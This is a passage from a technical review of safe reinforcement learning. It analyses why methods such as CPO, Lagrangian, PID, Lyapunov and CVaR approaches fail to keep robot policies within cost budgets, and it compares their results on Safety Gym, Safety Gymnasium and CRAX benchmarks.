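Gao and colleagues give this argument for algorithms that reduce estimated cost whenever the policy exceeds its cost budget. They then measured the bias during training with CPO and with a Lagrangian method by comparing the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several simulated tasks. Adding a constant to every estimate is not a reliable fix. When they tried this in place of their own, more selective correction, a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant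 of 3.

Small errors also matter more for cost than for reward. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an inaccurate reward critic can still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. A Lagrangian method, however, has to compare the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 5, the robot's true average cost is 5.2 and the critic estimates 4.8, the method lowers the Lagrange multiplier when it should raise it, and the next policy update gives cost too little weight.

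This particularly affects off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies so that they need fewer trials. The mixture of states in that data differs from the mixture the current policy visits, which makes the critic less accurate and the selection bias larger. Wu and colleagues compared an off-policy Lagrangian method's estimates with the average of 100 episodes and found that the estimates were far too low.

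With stored data, a bootstrapped critic can even diverge. Take a critic with one parameter w that estimates the future cost as w in a first state and 2w in a second. The first state always leads to the second, which ends the episode, and neither has any cost, so the right answer is w = 0. With a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an update from the first state is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w.$$

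If the stored data contain only this transition, w grows by almost 10% at each update, and after 100 updates it is more than 11,000 times its starting value. An update from the second state multiplies w by 0.6. A robot that follows its current policy visits both states equally often, so the two updates together shrink w towards zero. The divergence comes from combining a shared parameter, bootstrapping and a mixture of data that no policy would produce.

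*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses a method that fits one value to each state from the agent's transitions. The training target averages over the actions the agent took, including exploratory ones, while the update in the theory of optimal policies uses the best action. The two differ wherever the agent sometimes takes a worse action, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

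### One average in place of a test at every state

A robot with a camera has too many states to apply the Lyapunov test at each one. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* rewrites the tests as a single condition on the worst state. Finding the worst state makes gradient training unstable, so one version of the method replaces the maximum over all states with an average over the states in a batch.

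Suppose the robot spends 27 steps of a 30-step trip on pavements and 3 at road crossings. The new policy behaves as before on pavements but takes more risks at crossings, where each step now adds 1 to the expected cost. The margin in each test is 0.1. The average increase is (27 × 0 + 3 × 1)/30 = 0.1, so the policy passes the averaged test, although the increase at each crossing step is ten times the margin.

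If the robot visits crossings as often as before, the extra cost is 3 per trip, and the total rises from 2 to 5, which is still within the budget. But the new policy may choose a route with more crossings. If it spends 15 of its 30 steps at crossings, the extra cost is 15 and the total is 17. The test at every state would have prevented this.

The paper shows that the averaged and linearised condition is equivalent to CPO's when the unused budget is spread evenly. This version of the Lyapunov method therefore loses what distinguished it from CPO. Like CPO, it depends on the states that the old policy visited, so it needs a trust region.

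A second version keeps the test separate at each state. The network proposes an action, and a final layer changes it by the smallest amount that makes it pass the test. To make this fast, the layer uses a linear approximation of how expected cost changes with the action. Suppose the true expected cost contains a term of 0.1 times the square of the robot's speed, and the baseline drives at 1 metre per second. The slope there is 0.2, so under the linear approximation a margin of 0.1 allows a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The true increase at that speed is 0.1 × (2.25 − 1) = 0.125, which exceeds the margin by 0.025. Over 30 steps, the excess can add up to 0.75, even if the critic is perfect. The paper therefore claims safety throughout training only when "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation".

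### How CPO computes its update

For a neural network, CPO's exact update is too expensive to compute, so Achiam and colleagues approximate it. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the predicted reward and b the gradient of the predicted cost. The program solves

$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + b^\top x \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

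Reward and cost are now linear in x, and the matrix H describes how fast the policy's action probabilities change. The program estimates g, b, H and J_c(π_k) from one batch of episodes. With a single constraint, a formula gives the solution, but it requires the inverse of H. The network for a simulated humanoid in the experiments had roughly 9,000 parameters, so H has about 81 million entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids inverting H by approaching the answer in a series of steps that each require little computation, and the program uses the approximate result.

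The linear approximation can underestimate the true cost. Suppose the robot's average cost is 4 and moving a distance x in the chosen direction changes it to 4 + 2x + 3x². With a budget of 5, the linear version, 4 + 2x, allows x = 0.5, but the true cost there is 5.75. CPO therefore ends each update with a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the estimates from the batch satisfy the original constraints. In this example, halving the step to 0.25 gives a cost of 4.69, which is within the budget.

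The line search corrects linearisation errors but not sampling errors, because it checks the step against the same batch used to compute it. Like the exact update, it also does not account for changes in how often the robot visits each state.

These approximations sometimes leave the policy so far over the cost limit that CPO has to take a recovery step. To make this less likely, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost in most of their experiments. The extra cost at each step is the probability, according to a learned model, that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Near an obstacle, this extra cost rises before contact, while the real cost is still zero. But the margin's reliability depends on the learned model's accuracy, and no theorem establishes how large the margin has to be.

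### Batches that miss the disaster

All of these calculations start from a batch of episodes. If a disaster happens in one episode in 100, a batch of 20 has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing none.

In a harsher version of the café terrace example, the robot touches nothing on 95 of 100 trips, touches obstacles for 20 steps on each of four trips, and gets stuck in the terrace for 520 steps on one. Its average cost is 6, which is over the budget of 5. With batches of 20 trips, about 82% of batches don't include the terrace trip. The estimated cost in those batches averages about 0.8, so the algorithm treats the policy as safe and well under budget. In the other batches the estimate is at least 26. The estimates average to the correct cost over many batches, but the algorithm uses only one batch for each update.

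The problem is worse for methods that target the tail. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* calculates the variance of an estimate from N episodes of a given policy, divided by the square of the true value. This ratio scales as 1/(pN) for a direct count of violations with probability p, and as 1/(αN) for CVaR with tail fraction α. Estimating CVaR for the worst 1% of episodes instead of the worst 5% therefore takes about five times as many episodes for the same relative precision. With p = 0.01 and 20 episodes, the standard error of the estimated violation probability is 0.022, more than twice p.

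The usual CVaR method runs a batch of N episodes and computes its gradient from the αN worst ones. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, it learns from 20 episodes and discards 380. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its usual value. This requires some control over the training conditions, such as the roads or hours of the day for a driving agent.

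Discarding the better episodes also hides good strategies, a problem they call blindness to success. In their example, a maze has a short path and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes away an average of 32 points. The short path is better on average, while the long path has the better CVaR. But in the worst 5% of episodes, the agent has nearly always either met the guard or failed to reach the goal. Episodes in which it successfully takes the long path don't enter the gradient, so it never learns to prefer that path.

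Learning can stop when many episodes share the same bad return. At one point in training, 90% of episodes in the maze reached neither the guard nor the goal and had identical low returns. The gradient weights each of the worst 5% of episodes by how far its return falls below the threshold for that group. In the maze, that threshold equaled the shared return, so every weight was zero. Learning also stops for the delivery robot that takes the shortcut on half of its trips, because all of its worst trips have the same cost of 8.

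Sampling noise could in principle rescue the agent, if a batch happened to contain so many good episodes that the threshold moved. Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability of this. If a share β of episodes has the same worst result, and β is larger than α, the chance of escape within n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates. A larger batch makes things worse here because its gradient estimate is more reliably zero. This result is consistent with the convergence theorem for CVaR, which guarantees only a local optimum.

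### Step sizes that never shrink

The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume either that the program finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier λ, or that λ changes slowly enough for the policy to settle. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that training to convergence before every change of λ may take too much computation. The practical alternative is to update the policy and λ in parallel, one small step each.

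The proof by Chow and colleagues covers parallel updates, but the step sizes it requires separate very slowly. If the step sizes in round k are k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for λ, the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's is k^−0.2. After 10,000 rounds, λ's step size is still 16% of the policy's, and it falls to 1% only after 10 billion rounds. Kungurtsev and colleagues describe this separation of timescales as the standard approach in theory and add that it typically requires careful tuning, although some recent analyses use a single timescale. Programs often use constant step sizes instead. Achiam and colleagues did so for the multiplier in the Lagrangian method they compared with CPO. Yang and colleagues do so for every update and consider the simplicity an advantage.

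With a constant step size, sampling noise never averages out. The café robot's cost per trip has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 12.5, so the average of a 20-trip batch has a standard error of 2.8. With a step size of 0.05, this noise randomly changes λ by about 0.14 per round, when the correct λ may be only 0.5.

The policy then tends to swing back and forth across its limit. *SGPC* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods still show severe oscillations in reward and cost, especially near the boundary of the safe set.

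Such swings count as safe under some theorems. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, where episodes under budget offset episodes over budget, from hard violation, which counts only the excesses. Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot alternates between a policy with a cost of 8 per episode and one with a cost of 2. After 1,000 episodes, its soft violation is 0 and its hard violation is 1,500. A bound on soft violation can therefore hold even though every second episode is 3 over budget.

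### What recent theory assumes about the network

Some recent theorems allow for sampling error but still assume that the network can represent the function it is meant to learn. Yang and colleagues prove that the excess cost falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data, even for neural networks. They assume that the class of networks contains the true cost function of every policy, and acknowledge that this makes the approximation error zero. The remaining error then comes only from limited data, so collecting more data can reduce it. If no setting of the network's parameters gives the true costs, part of the error remains however much data the designer collects.

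They also assume that the dataset covers every situation the learned policy will meet. The bound grows with √𝒞, where 𝒞 is the largest ratio between how often the new policy can visit a state and action and how often the policy that collected the data visited them. If an alley appears in one step in 1,000 in the data and the new policy spends one step in 10 there, 𝒞 is at least 100 and the bound is at least 10 times looser than with perfect coverage. If the new policy visits the alley but the data don't include it, the theorem gives no bound.

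Their cost bound also doesn't cover the policy a robot would use. *LexiSafe* trains the policy first to reduce cost and then to increase reward, and the cost theorem covers only the policy after the first stage. The reward theorem covers the final policy. Yang and colleagues assume that the second stage preserves what the first achieved, and say that this should hold empirically.

Other strong results avoid approximation error by covering only simple models. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that an algorithm can come within ε of both the best reward and the cost limit after about SAH³/ε² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the episode length. For the robot on a grid with 8 million state-action pairs, 30 steps per trip and ε = 1, that is more than 200 billion trips, ignoring constants and logarithms. In *Provably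 Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on the number of states and proved that the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. Their theorem covers linear CMDPs, where fixed features of each state and action describe the costs and transitions exactly. They say that theoretical results for function approximation remain scarce.

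*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) covers the case where the features must also be learned, for environments whose transition probabilities have a simple hidden structure. Errors in the learned features accumulate, and the bounds grow as K^(3/4) over K episodes, compared with K^(1/2) when the features are given. After a million episodes, that is about 0.03 per episode instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Nobody has proved that the slower rate is unavoidable, so part of the difference may come from the method of proof.

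*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) comes closer to the networks that people use, because it keeps the approximation error in the result. For a limit on long-run cost per step, the average violation after T samples is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}},$$

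where ε_bias measures what the policy network can't represent and ε_app what the critic can't. More data shrinks only the first term. If both errors are 0.01 and the constants are 1, the other two terms add up to 0.2 per step. The robot's whole budget of 5 over 30 steps is 0.17 per step. Reducing the permitted violation to 0.01 would require both errors to be about 0.000025.

Kolomeytsev separates the error further, into six parts that come from fitting the network, reusing transitions, constructing targets, replaying old data, selecting actions and exploring. A weighted sum of the six bounds how much reward the learned policy loses. The theorem identifies the measurements a guarantee would need, but it concerns reward rather than a cost budget. For the version that replays old data, as practical programs do, it establishes only how the six parts would have to shrink. Gao and colleagues address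 the critic's bias directly, but they prove that their corrected critic converges only in the case of a finite problem with a lookup table, shrinking step sizes and infinitely many visits to every state and action.

### A void guarantee is not an unsafe policy

When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the policy may still be safe. In the example where the critic underestimates the baseline by 1, the cost could reach 6, but training might well end with a policy with a cost of 4. If the critic overestimates the baseline by 1 and the tests are otherwise correct, the true cost stays below 4 and the robot gives up some reward.

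In some experiments, policies behaved safely without a valid guarantee. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO nearly satisfied its constraints in simulation without the extra safety margin, despite the approximations in its update. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, 82 of 90 training runs kept the rate of costly episodes below the 2% limit, though most of those runs did not satisfy the Cantelli constraint.

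An engineer who knew the size of the errors could restore the guarantee by lowering the budget. If η were at most 0.05 and trips lasted 30 steps, setting the algorithm's budget to 3.5 would keep the true cost within 5. But η, like the ε in CPO's bound, is a maximum over all states, so the engineer can't measure it from any batch of trips.

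## Benchmark experiments on average cost

Even where no proof applies, an engineer can measure the average cost of trained policies. Researchers usually do this in simulation, where a robot's collisions hurt no one. They train several algorithms on the same tasks with the same cost budget. Two runs of the same program can produce very different policies, so researchers also repeat each run with different random seeds, which determine the initial network weights and the sampled actions.

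### The first tests of CPO

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task in 2017. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip that is narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The agent was a point moving on a plane, a four-legged "ant" or a simple humanoid, and the experiments covered every combination except the humanoid in Gather. The policy networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The point tasks used five seeds each, and the other tasks used ten. Cost budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10.

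Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region and line search. The two differed mainly in how they weighted cost. CPO calculates a new weight from scratch at every update, while the Lagrangian method gradually adjusts its weight, called the multiplier. They started the multiplier at zero and used the better of the two step sizes they tried.

CPO stayed approximately within the cost limit in all five tasks, and in the two point tasks its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In the ant's Circle task, its cost was close to the limit until around the 350th update, when the ant learned to run. The cost then jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point tasks but could greatly reduce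 the reward.

CPO did far better than its theorem guarantees, so the proof does not explain this success. The discount factor was 0.995, which makes the bound even looser than at 0.99.

Cost shaping, which adds a safety margin for predicted danger to the cost, explains part of the result. In every task except the point's Gather task, the algorithms limited this shaped cost, and the main learning curves plot it. The margin is never negative, so a policy whose shaped cost equals the limit has a real cost at or below it. For the same reason, a spike in the Lagrangian method's shaped cost does not prove that its real cost exceeded the budget. When Achiam and colleagues compared CPO's real cost with and without the margin, the margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

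CPO also needed some tuning of the setting that controls how far ahead its estimates of the cost advantage extend. At the highest value, CPO greatly overestimated the cost gradient for the ant and the humanoid, and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three values and used 0.5 for these two bodies.

### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues obtained the opposite result, unfavourable to CPO, on Safety Gym's simulated navigation tasks. Joshua Achiam, one of CPO's inventors, was a lead author of both studies.

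Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which moves on a plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals. Each task has two constrained difficulty levels, making 18 environments. The hazards include forbidden circles on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Every episode has a new random layout, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25, a robot may spend up to 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

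The benchmark compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both limit how much each update changes the policy, TRPO with an explicit trust region and PPO with a simpler rule that removes the incentive for large changes. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per environment.

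To average over such different tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. The violation score is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, divided by the same amount for PPO. It is zero for a policy within the limit. The training cost score is the average cost per step over all of training, divided by PPO's.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Training cost |
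|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

In a task where PPO's cost is 85 per episode and the limit is 25, these violation scores correspond to costs of about 61 for CPO, 27 for PPO-Lagrangian and 26 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO is meant to keep every policy near the limit during training, yet it incurred 2.6 times as much cost during training as PPO-Lagrangian. It earned much more reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that violates its constraint below every agent that satisfies it.

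On Doggo, no algorithm learned to walk both usefully and safely. PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5%. A robot that makes no progress on its task can easily avoid hazards, so the two algorithms' low violations are weak evidence that the Lagrangian method works. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return, but its violation was larger than PPO's.

The Lagrangian methods also kept constraint violations lower than CPO did in cases where the robots did the task. With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return with a violation of 0.014, while CPO matched PPO's return but had a violation of 0.353.

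### Why the two studies disagree

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They didn't measure the errors, and the studies differed in many other ways.

| | CPO experiments (2017) | Safety Gym (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin added to cost | In four of five tasks | None |
| Hidden layers | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
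| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Episodes per batch | About 50 to 3,300 | 30 or 60 |
| Tuning of the Lagrangian method | Better of two step sizes | By hand |
| Seeds | 5 or 10 | 3 |

The missing safety margin is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in 2017 CPO nearly met its limits without one. Smaller batches probably contributed, since a cost estimate from 30 episodes is noisier than one from several hundred. Better tuning may also have helped the Lagrangian methods.

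How each method responds to a persistent error may also matter. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5, and every CPO update leaves the cost 1 higher than CPO predicted. At a cost of 6, CPO plans a reduction of 1, but the cost stays at 6. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the measured cost fell to 5, whatever the source of the error. This would explain why Lagrangian methods met the limit "despite approximation errors", as Ray and colleagues put it. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require changing one factor at a time.

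More recent experiments support the result for CPO but not always the one for Lagrangian methods. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, CPO earned relatively high returns, but its cost stayed close to the limit or above it. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the cost limit for long periods of training.

### Oscillating multipliers

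Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used control theory to explain why the multiplier λ overshoots. The standard update makes λ a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. This total corrects persistent errors, but it keeps growing until the cost has fallen back to the budget, so λ is highest just when the robot no longer needs a stronger penalty. The cost then drops well below the budget, λ slowly falls and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

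Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running total of Δ (kept at zero or above), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three K values.

Suppose the delivery robot's cost is 5, 7, 8 and 5 in four successive rounds, with a budget of 5. With K_I = 0.05 and K_P = K_D = 0, λ is 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. Raising K_P and K_D to 0.1 changes λ to 0, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.25. The penalty is then strongest while the cost is high or rising, and weakens as soon as the cost returns to the budget.

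In one of the hardest Doggo tasks, with a cost limit of 50, increasing K_I alone reduced the oscillations but eventually lowered the return. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns high. In all four environments that Stooke and colleagues tested this way, the proportional term also reduced the total excess cost during training for a wide range of K_I, averaged over four runs per setting. A derivative term prevented the initial overshoot in a Doggo task with a cost limit of 200.

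These experiments compared PID control with the ordinary Lagrangian method, not with CPO. A limit of 200 also allows Doggo to act unsafely in a fifth of its steps, so the results do not show that PID control solves the tasks that the Lagrangian methods failed in 2019 with a limit of 25.

### Sensitivity to the multiplier and the cost limit

A larger study, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent advantage for PID control. It included 2,480 training runs on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Four were navigation tasks for the Point robot, and four rewarded walking or running robots for speed while limiting how often they broke a speed limit. For each task, the researchers trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each multiplier. They used the resulting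 curve of achievable return against cost to choose the best fixed multiplier for each cost limit.

The best multiplier varied widely, even though the program rescaled the gradients to make multipliers comparable between tasks. With a limit of 25, the best multiplier was 0.73 in the Point robot's push task and 4.33 in its button task. Tightening the button task's limit to 10 raised it to 7.95. Anyone using a fixed penalty would therefore have to retune it for each new task or limit.

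Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary gradient update and a PID update at two cost limits per task, again with ten seeds. The table summarises the average costs over the last 5% of training in these 16 settings.

| Multiplier | Average cost within the limit | Largest excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 9 of 16 | 27% |
| Gradient update | 12 of 16 | 11% |
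| PID update | 9 of 16 | 175% |

The PID update's worst result was in the Point robot's goal task, where its cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. Its return there was more than three times the gradient update's, so comparing returns alone can be misleading.

The PID settings probably explain much of the difference from the 2020 results. Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration, with a proportional gain K_P of 0.0001 and no derivative term, while Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The two programs may scale costs differently, but such a small gain leaves little of the immediate response that makes PID control useful. Spoor and colleagues say their configuration is the most common in practice, so their results are still relevant to people who use standard settings.

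The ranking also changed with the limit. In the push task, only the gradient update met a limit of 10, and only the PID update met a limit of 25. How steeply return rises with cost helps explain such reversals. In the Point robot's Circle task, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and hardly at all after that, so a limit of 10 is a serious restriction and a limit of 100 is not. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every algorithm at several limits, such as 15 and 40 for the goal task instead of the customary 25.

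Averages over seeds can also hide unsafe runs. With a limit of 25, the PID update's cost in the button task averaged 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4. If the costs were spread evenly around their average, about half of the runs broke the limit. This matters to an engineer who trains one robot, because they get the result of a single run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should set a stricter limit during training to allow for this.

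### Newer ways to set the multiplier

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a multiplier update based on active disturbance rejection control. The method continually estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier, such as noise and shifts in the policy, and sets λ to counteract them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of it. Compared with existing methods, it reduced the frequency of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. These are the largest improvements in a set of experiments, so a typical improvement would be smaller.

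The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly. If the initial cost is 60 and steady, and the limit is 25, the target at time t is

$$25 + 35\,(1 + kt)\,e^{-kt},$$

where k sets the speed. The target is about 51 when kt is 1, 32 when it is 3 and 26 when it is 5. This avoids the abrupt corrections that cause oscillation, but it deliberately allows the robot to exceed its real limit early in training. The accompanying theorem compares how accurately the new update and integral control estimate disturbances. It does not bound the cost of any policy, and it assumes known limits on how strongly the disturbances depend on the cost and its rate of change.

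A single multiplier gives cost the same weight everywhere, which can make a robot too cautious on an empty pavement and not cautious enough at a crossing. Limits that apply at every state require a separate multiplier for each state, and when there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to output the multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this makes oscillation worse. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous crossing also raises it in similar but safe places. When the policy starts avoiding the crossing, the network gets fewer training examples from it and may stop assigning it a high multiplier.

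Their method calculates a target multiplier at each sampled state and trains the network to match it, instead of updating the network's parameters directly in the direction of the violation. It also adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting. They report better safety and return than existing methods, with more stable training. Their proof that the multipliers converge assumes an exact solution to each round's policy problem, which a neural network only approximates. The method also enforces a different requirement from an average budget, so its results do not show which update is best for limiting average cost.

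### The broadest recent comparison

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe algorithms on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels. Their simulator runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to train each policy for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The cost limit was 25 per episode in every setting. For each algorithm, the table shows the number of settings, out of 24, in which its average cost was below the limit, and the number in which it had the highest reward among the algorithms that met the limit.

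| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Within limit | Highest reward within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Gradient update of the multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region and cost constraint | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | PID update of the multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
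| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian again met the limit most reliably but often earned little reward. In the hardest version of the push task, it earned a reward of 5.8, while FOCOPS earned 40.8 at almost the same cost. In the hardest task for a six-legged robot, which had to walk without letting its restricted feet touch the ground, every algorithm that met the limit earned almost no reward.

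The count of settings within the limit exaggerates some differences. PPO-PID exceeded the limit in five settings, but its cost there was never above 26.5, whereas PPO-Sauté's cost in the hardest push task was almost 294.

A method can also exceed the cost limit during training even if its final policy meets it. On the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues measured the excess cost throughout training for P3O, FOCOPS and the two multiplier methods. P3O learned fastest on average but had the largest excess in seven of the eight tasks. In a task that limited a humanoid's speed, all four methods ended within the limit, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout.

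PPO-PID had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either exceeded the limit. This agrees with the results of Stooke and colleagues, and the settings again seem to matter. The proportional gain was 10 on cost per step. For a 1,000-step episode, that equals 0.01 per unit of episode cost, which is 100 times the gain Spoor and colleagues used.

*CRAX* did not include CPO, so it can't settle the disagreement between the 2017 and 2019 studies, but it does help to judge how reliable small experiments are. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the easiest level and calculated how uncertain the results would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was on average ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. In two tasks, three seeds happened to agree and gave a misleadingly narrow interval. A result for a single Safety Gym environment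 is therefore weak evidence, because it comes from only three seeds. The overall Safety Gym comparison is much stronger, because it averages over 18 environments and CPO's violation was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method.

Ordinary training settings can also change the ranking. PPO has a setting that controls how much each update may change the policy. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O in the easiest push task from 25–34 to more than 80. FOCOPS doesn't use this setting, so its reward of 50 went from the highest to the lowest. Costs stayed within about one unit of the limit in all these runs. Conclusions about which method meets its cost limit are therefore more robust than conclusions about which earns the most reward.

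The tasks were harder when the robots received camera images instead of positions, speeds and distances as numbers. In five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a useful policy from images, even without a cost constraint. In the other three, the robots earned less reward and met the cost limit less reliably.

### From simulated robots to real ones

Safety Gym provided a clear counterexample to the expectation that CPO would keep neural policies close to their cost limit throughout training. Benchmarks can refute general claims in this way, but they cannot prove that a method will always meet its limit, because one that does so in 24 settings may fail in the next. Simulation is the only practical way to repeat an experiment hundreds of times with one setting changed, which is how researchers could find out why CPO's results differed.

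This much training would be hard to do on a real robot. A Safety Gym robot that met its limit exactly in every episode would still take 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training. For Doggo, the figure is 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods without a model or a memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them. A delivery robot could not learn this way on a real pavement, so the practical use of these algorithms is to train in simulation and then deploy the finished policy.

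A policy trained in Safety Gym and then deployed on a real robot encounters conditions that the simulator left out. Safety Gym's distance sensors take the positions of objects directly from the simulation by default, so they never miss a pillar because of glare or rain. The test layouts are random, but they come from the same distribution as the training layouts. A robot that meets a cost limit on average over this distribution may exceed it on a street with twice as many obstacles.

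Even a change of simulator affects some results. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on nearly the same speed-limited ant task in *CRAX* and in Safety Gymnasium, with ten seeds each. Both versions ended with a return of about 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around the limit of 25. But the *CRAX* version reached its final return in about half as many steps and exceeded the limit less during training. The versions differed in physics and in details of the algorithm, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

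Most of these studies score algorithms by average cost, which can hide episodes with very high cost. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead measured the violation rate, the share of episodes that broke the constraint. It compared a new method with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, P3O and others on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds. The new method had a low violation rate on all four tasks, though on the Point and Car tasks the rate fell to that level only after the early part of training.

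## Experiments that measure the worst episodes

Researchers who measure more than average cost record how often episodes exceed the limit, how high the cost is in the worst few percent of episodes, or both. Some methods target these quantities directly.

### What a shorter tail costs

Chow and colleagues tested their methods for limiting CVaR, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, on two simulated tasks. In the purchasing task, a buyer must buy within 20 steps, and waiting costs 0.1 per step. The price starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. The policies used fixed features with adjustable weights, not neural networks. Chow and colleagues simulated each finished policy 10,000 times, so the worst 5% contained 500 runs, enough for a fairly precise average.

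Both kinds of algorithm met the CVaR limit of 3, but both worsened the overall average. The policy-gradient method cut the tail average, taken over the worst 5% of runs, by 55% and raised the overall average by 70%. The actor-critic method cut the tail average by 34% and raised the overall average by only 21%.

The chance constraint had opposite effects on the worst runs of the two algorithms. With the policy-gradient method, it cut the tail average from 4.46 to 2.06, almost as far as the CVaR limit did. With the actor-critic method, it raised the tail average from 3.33 to 4.01 and the overall average from 1.11 to 1.82. The actor-critic buyer's cost exceeded 3 less often, as intended, but was higher when it did.

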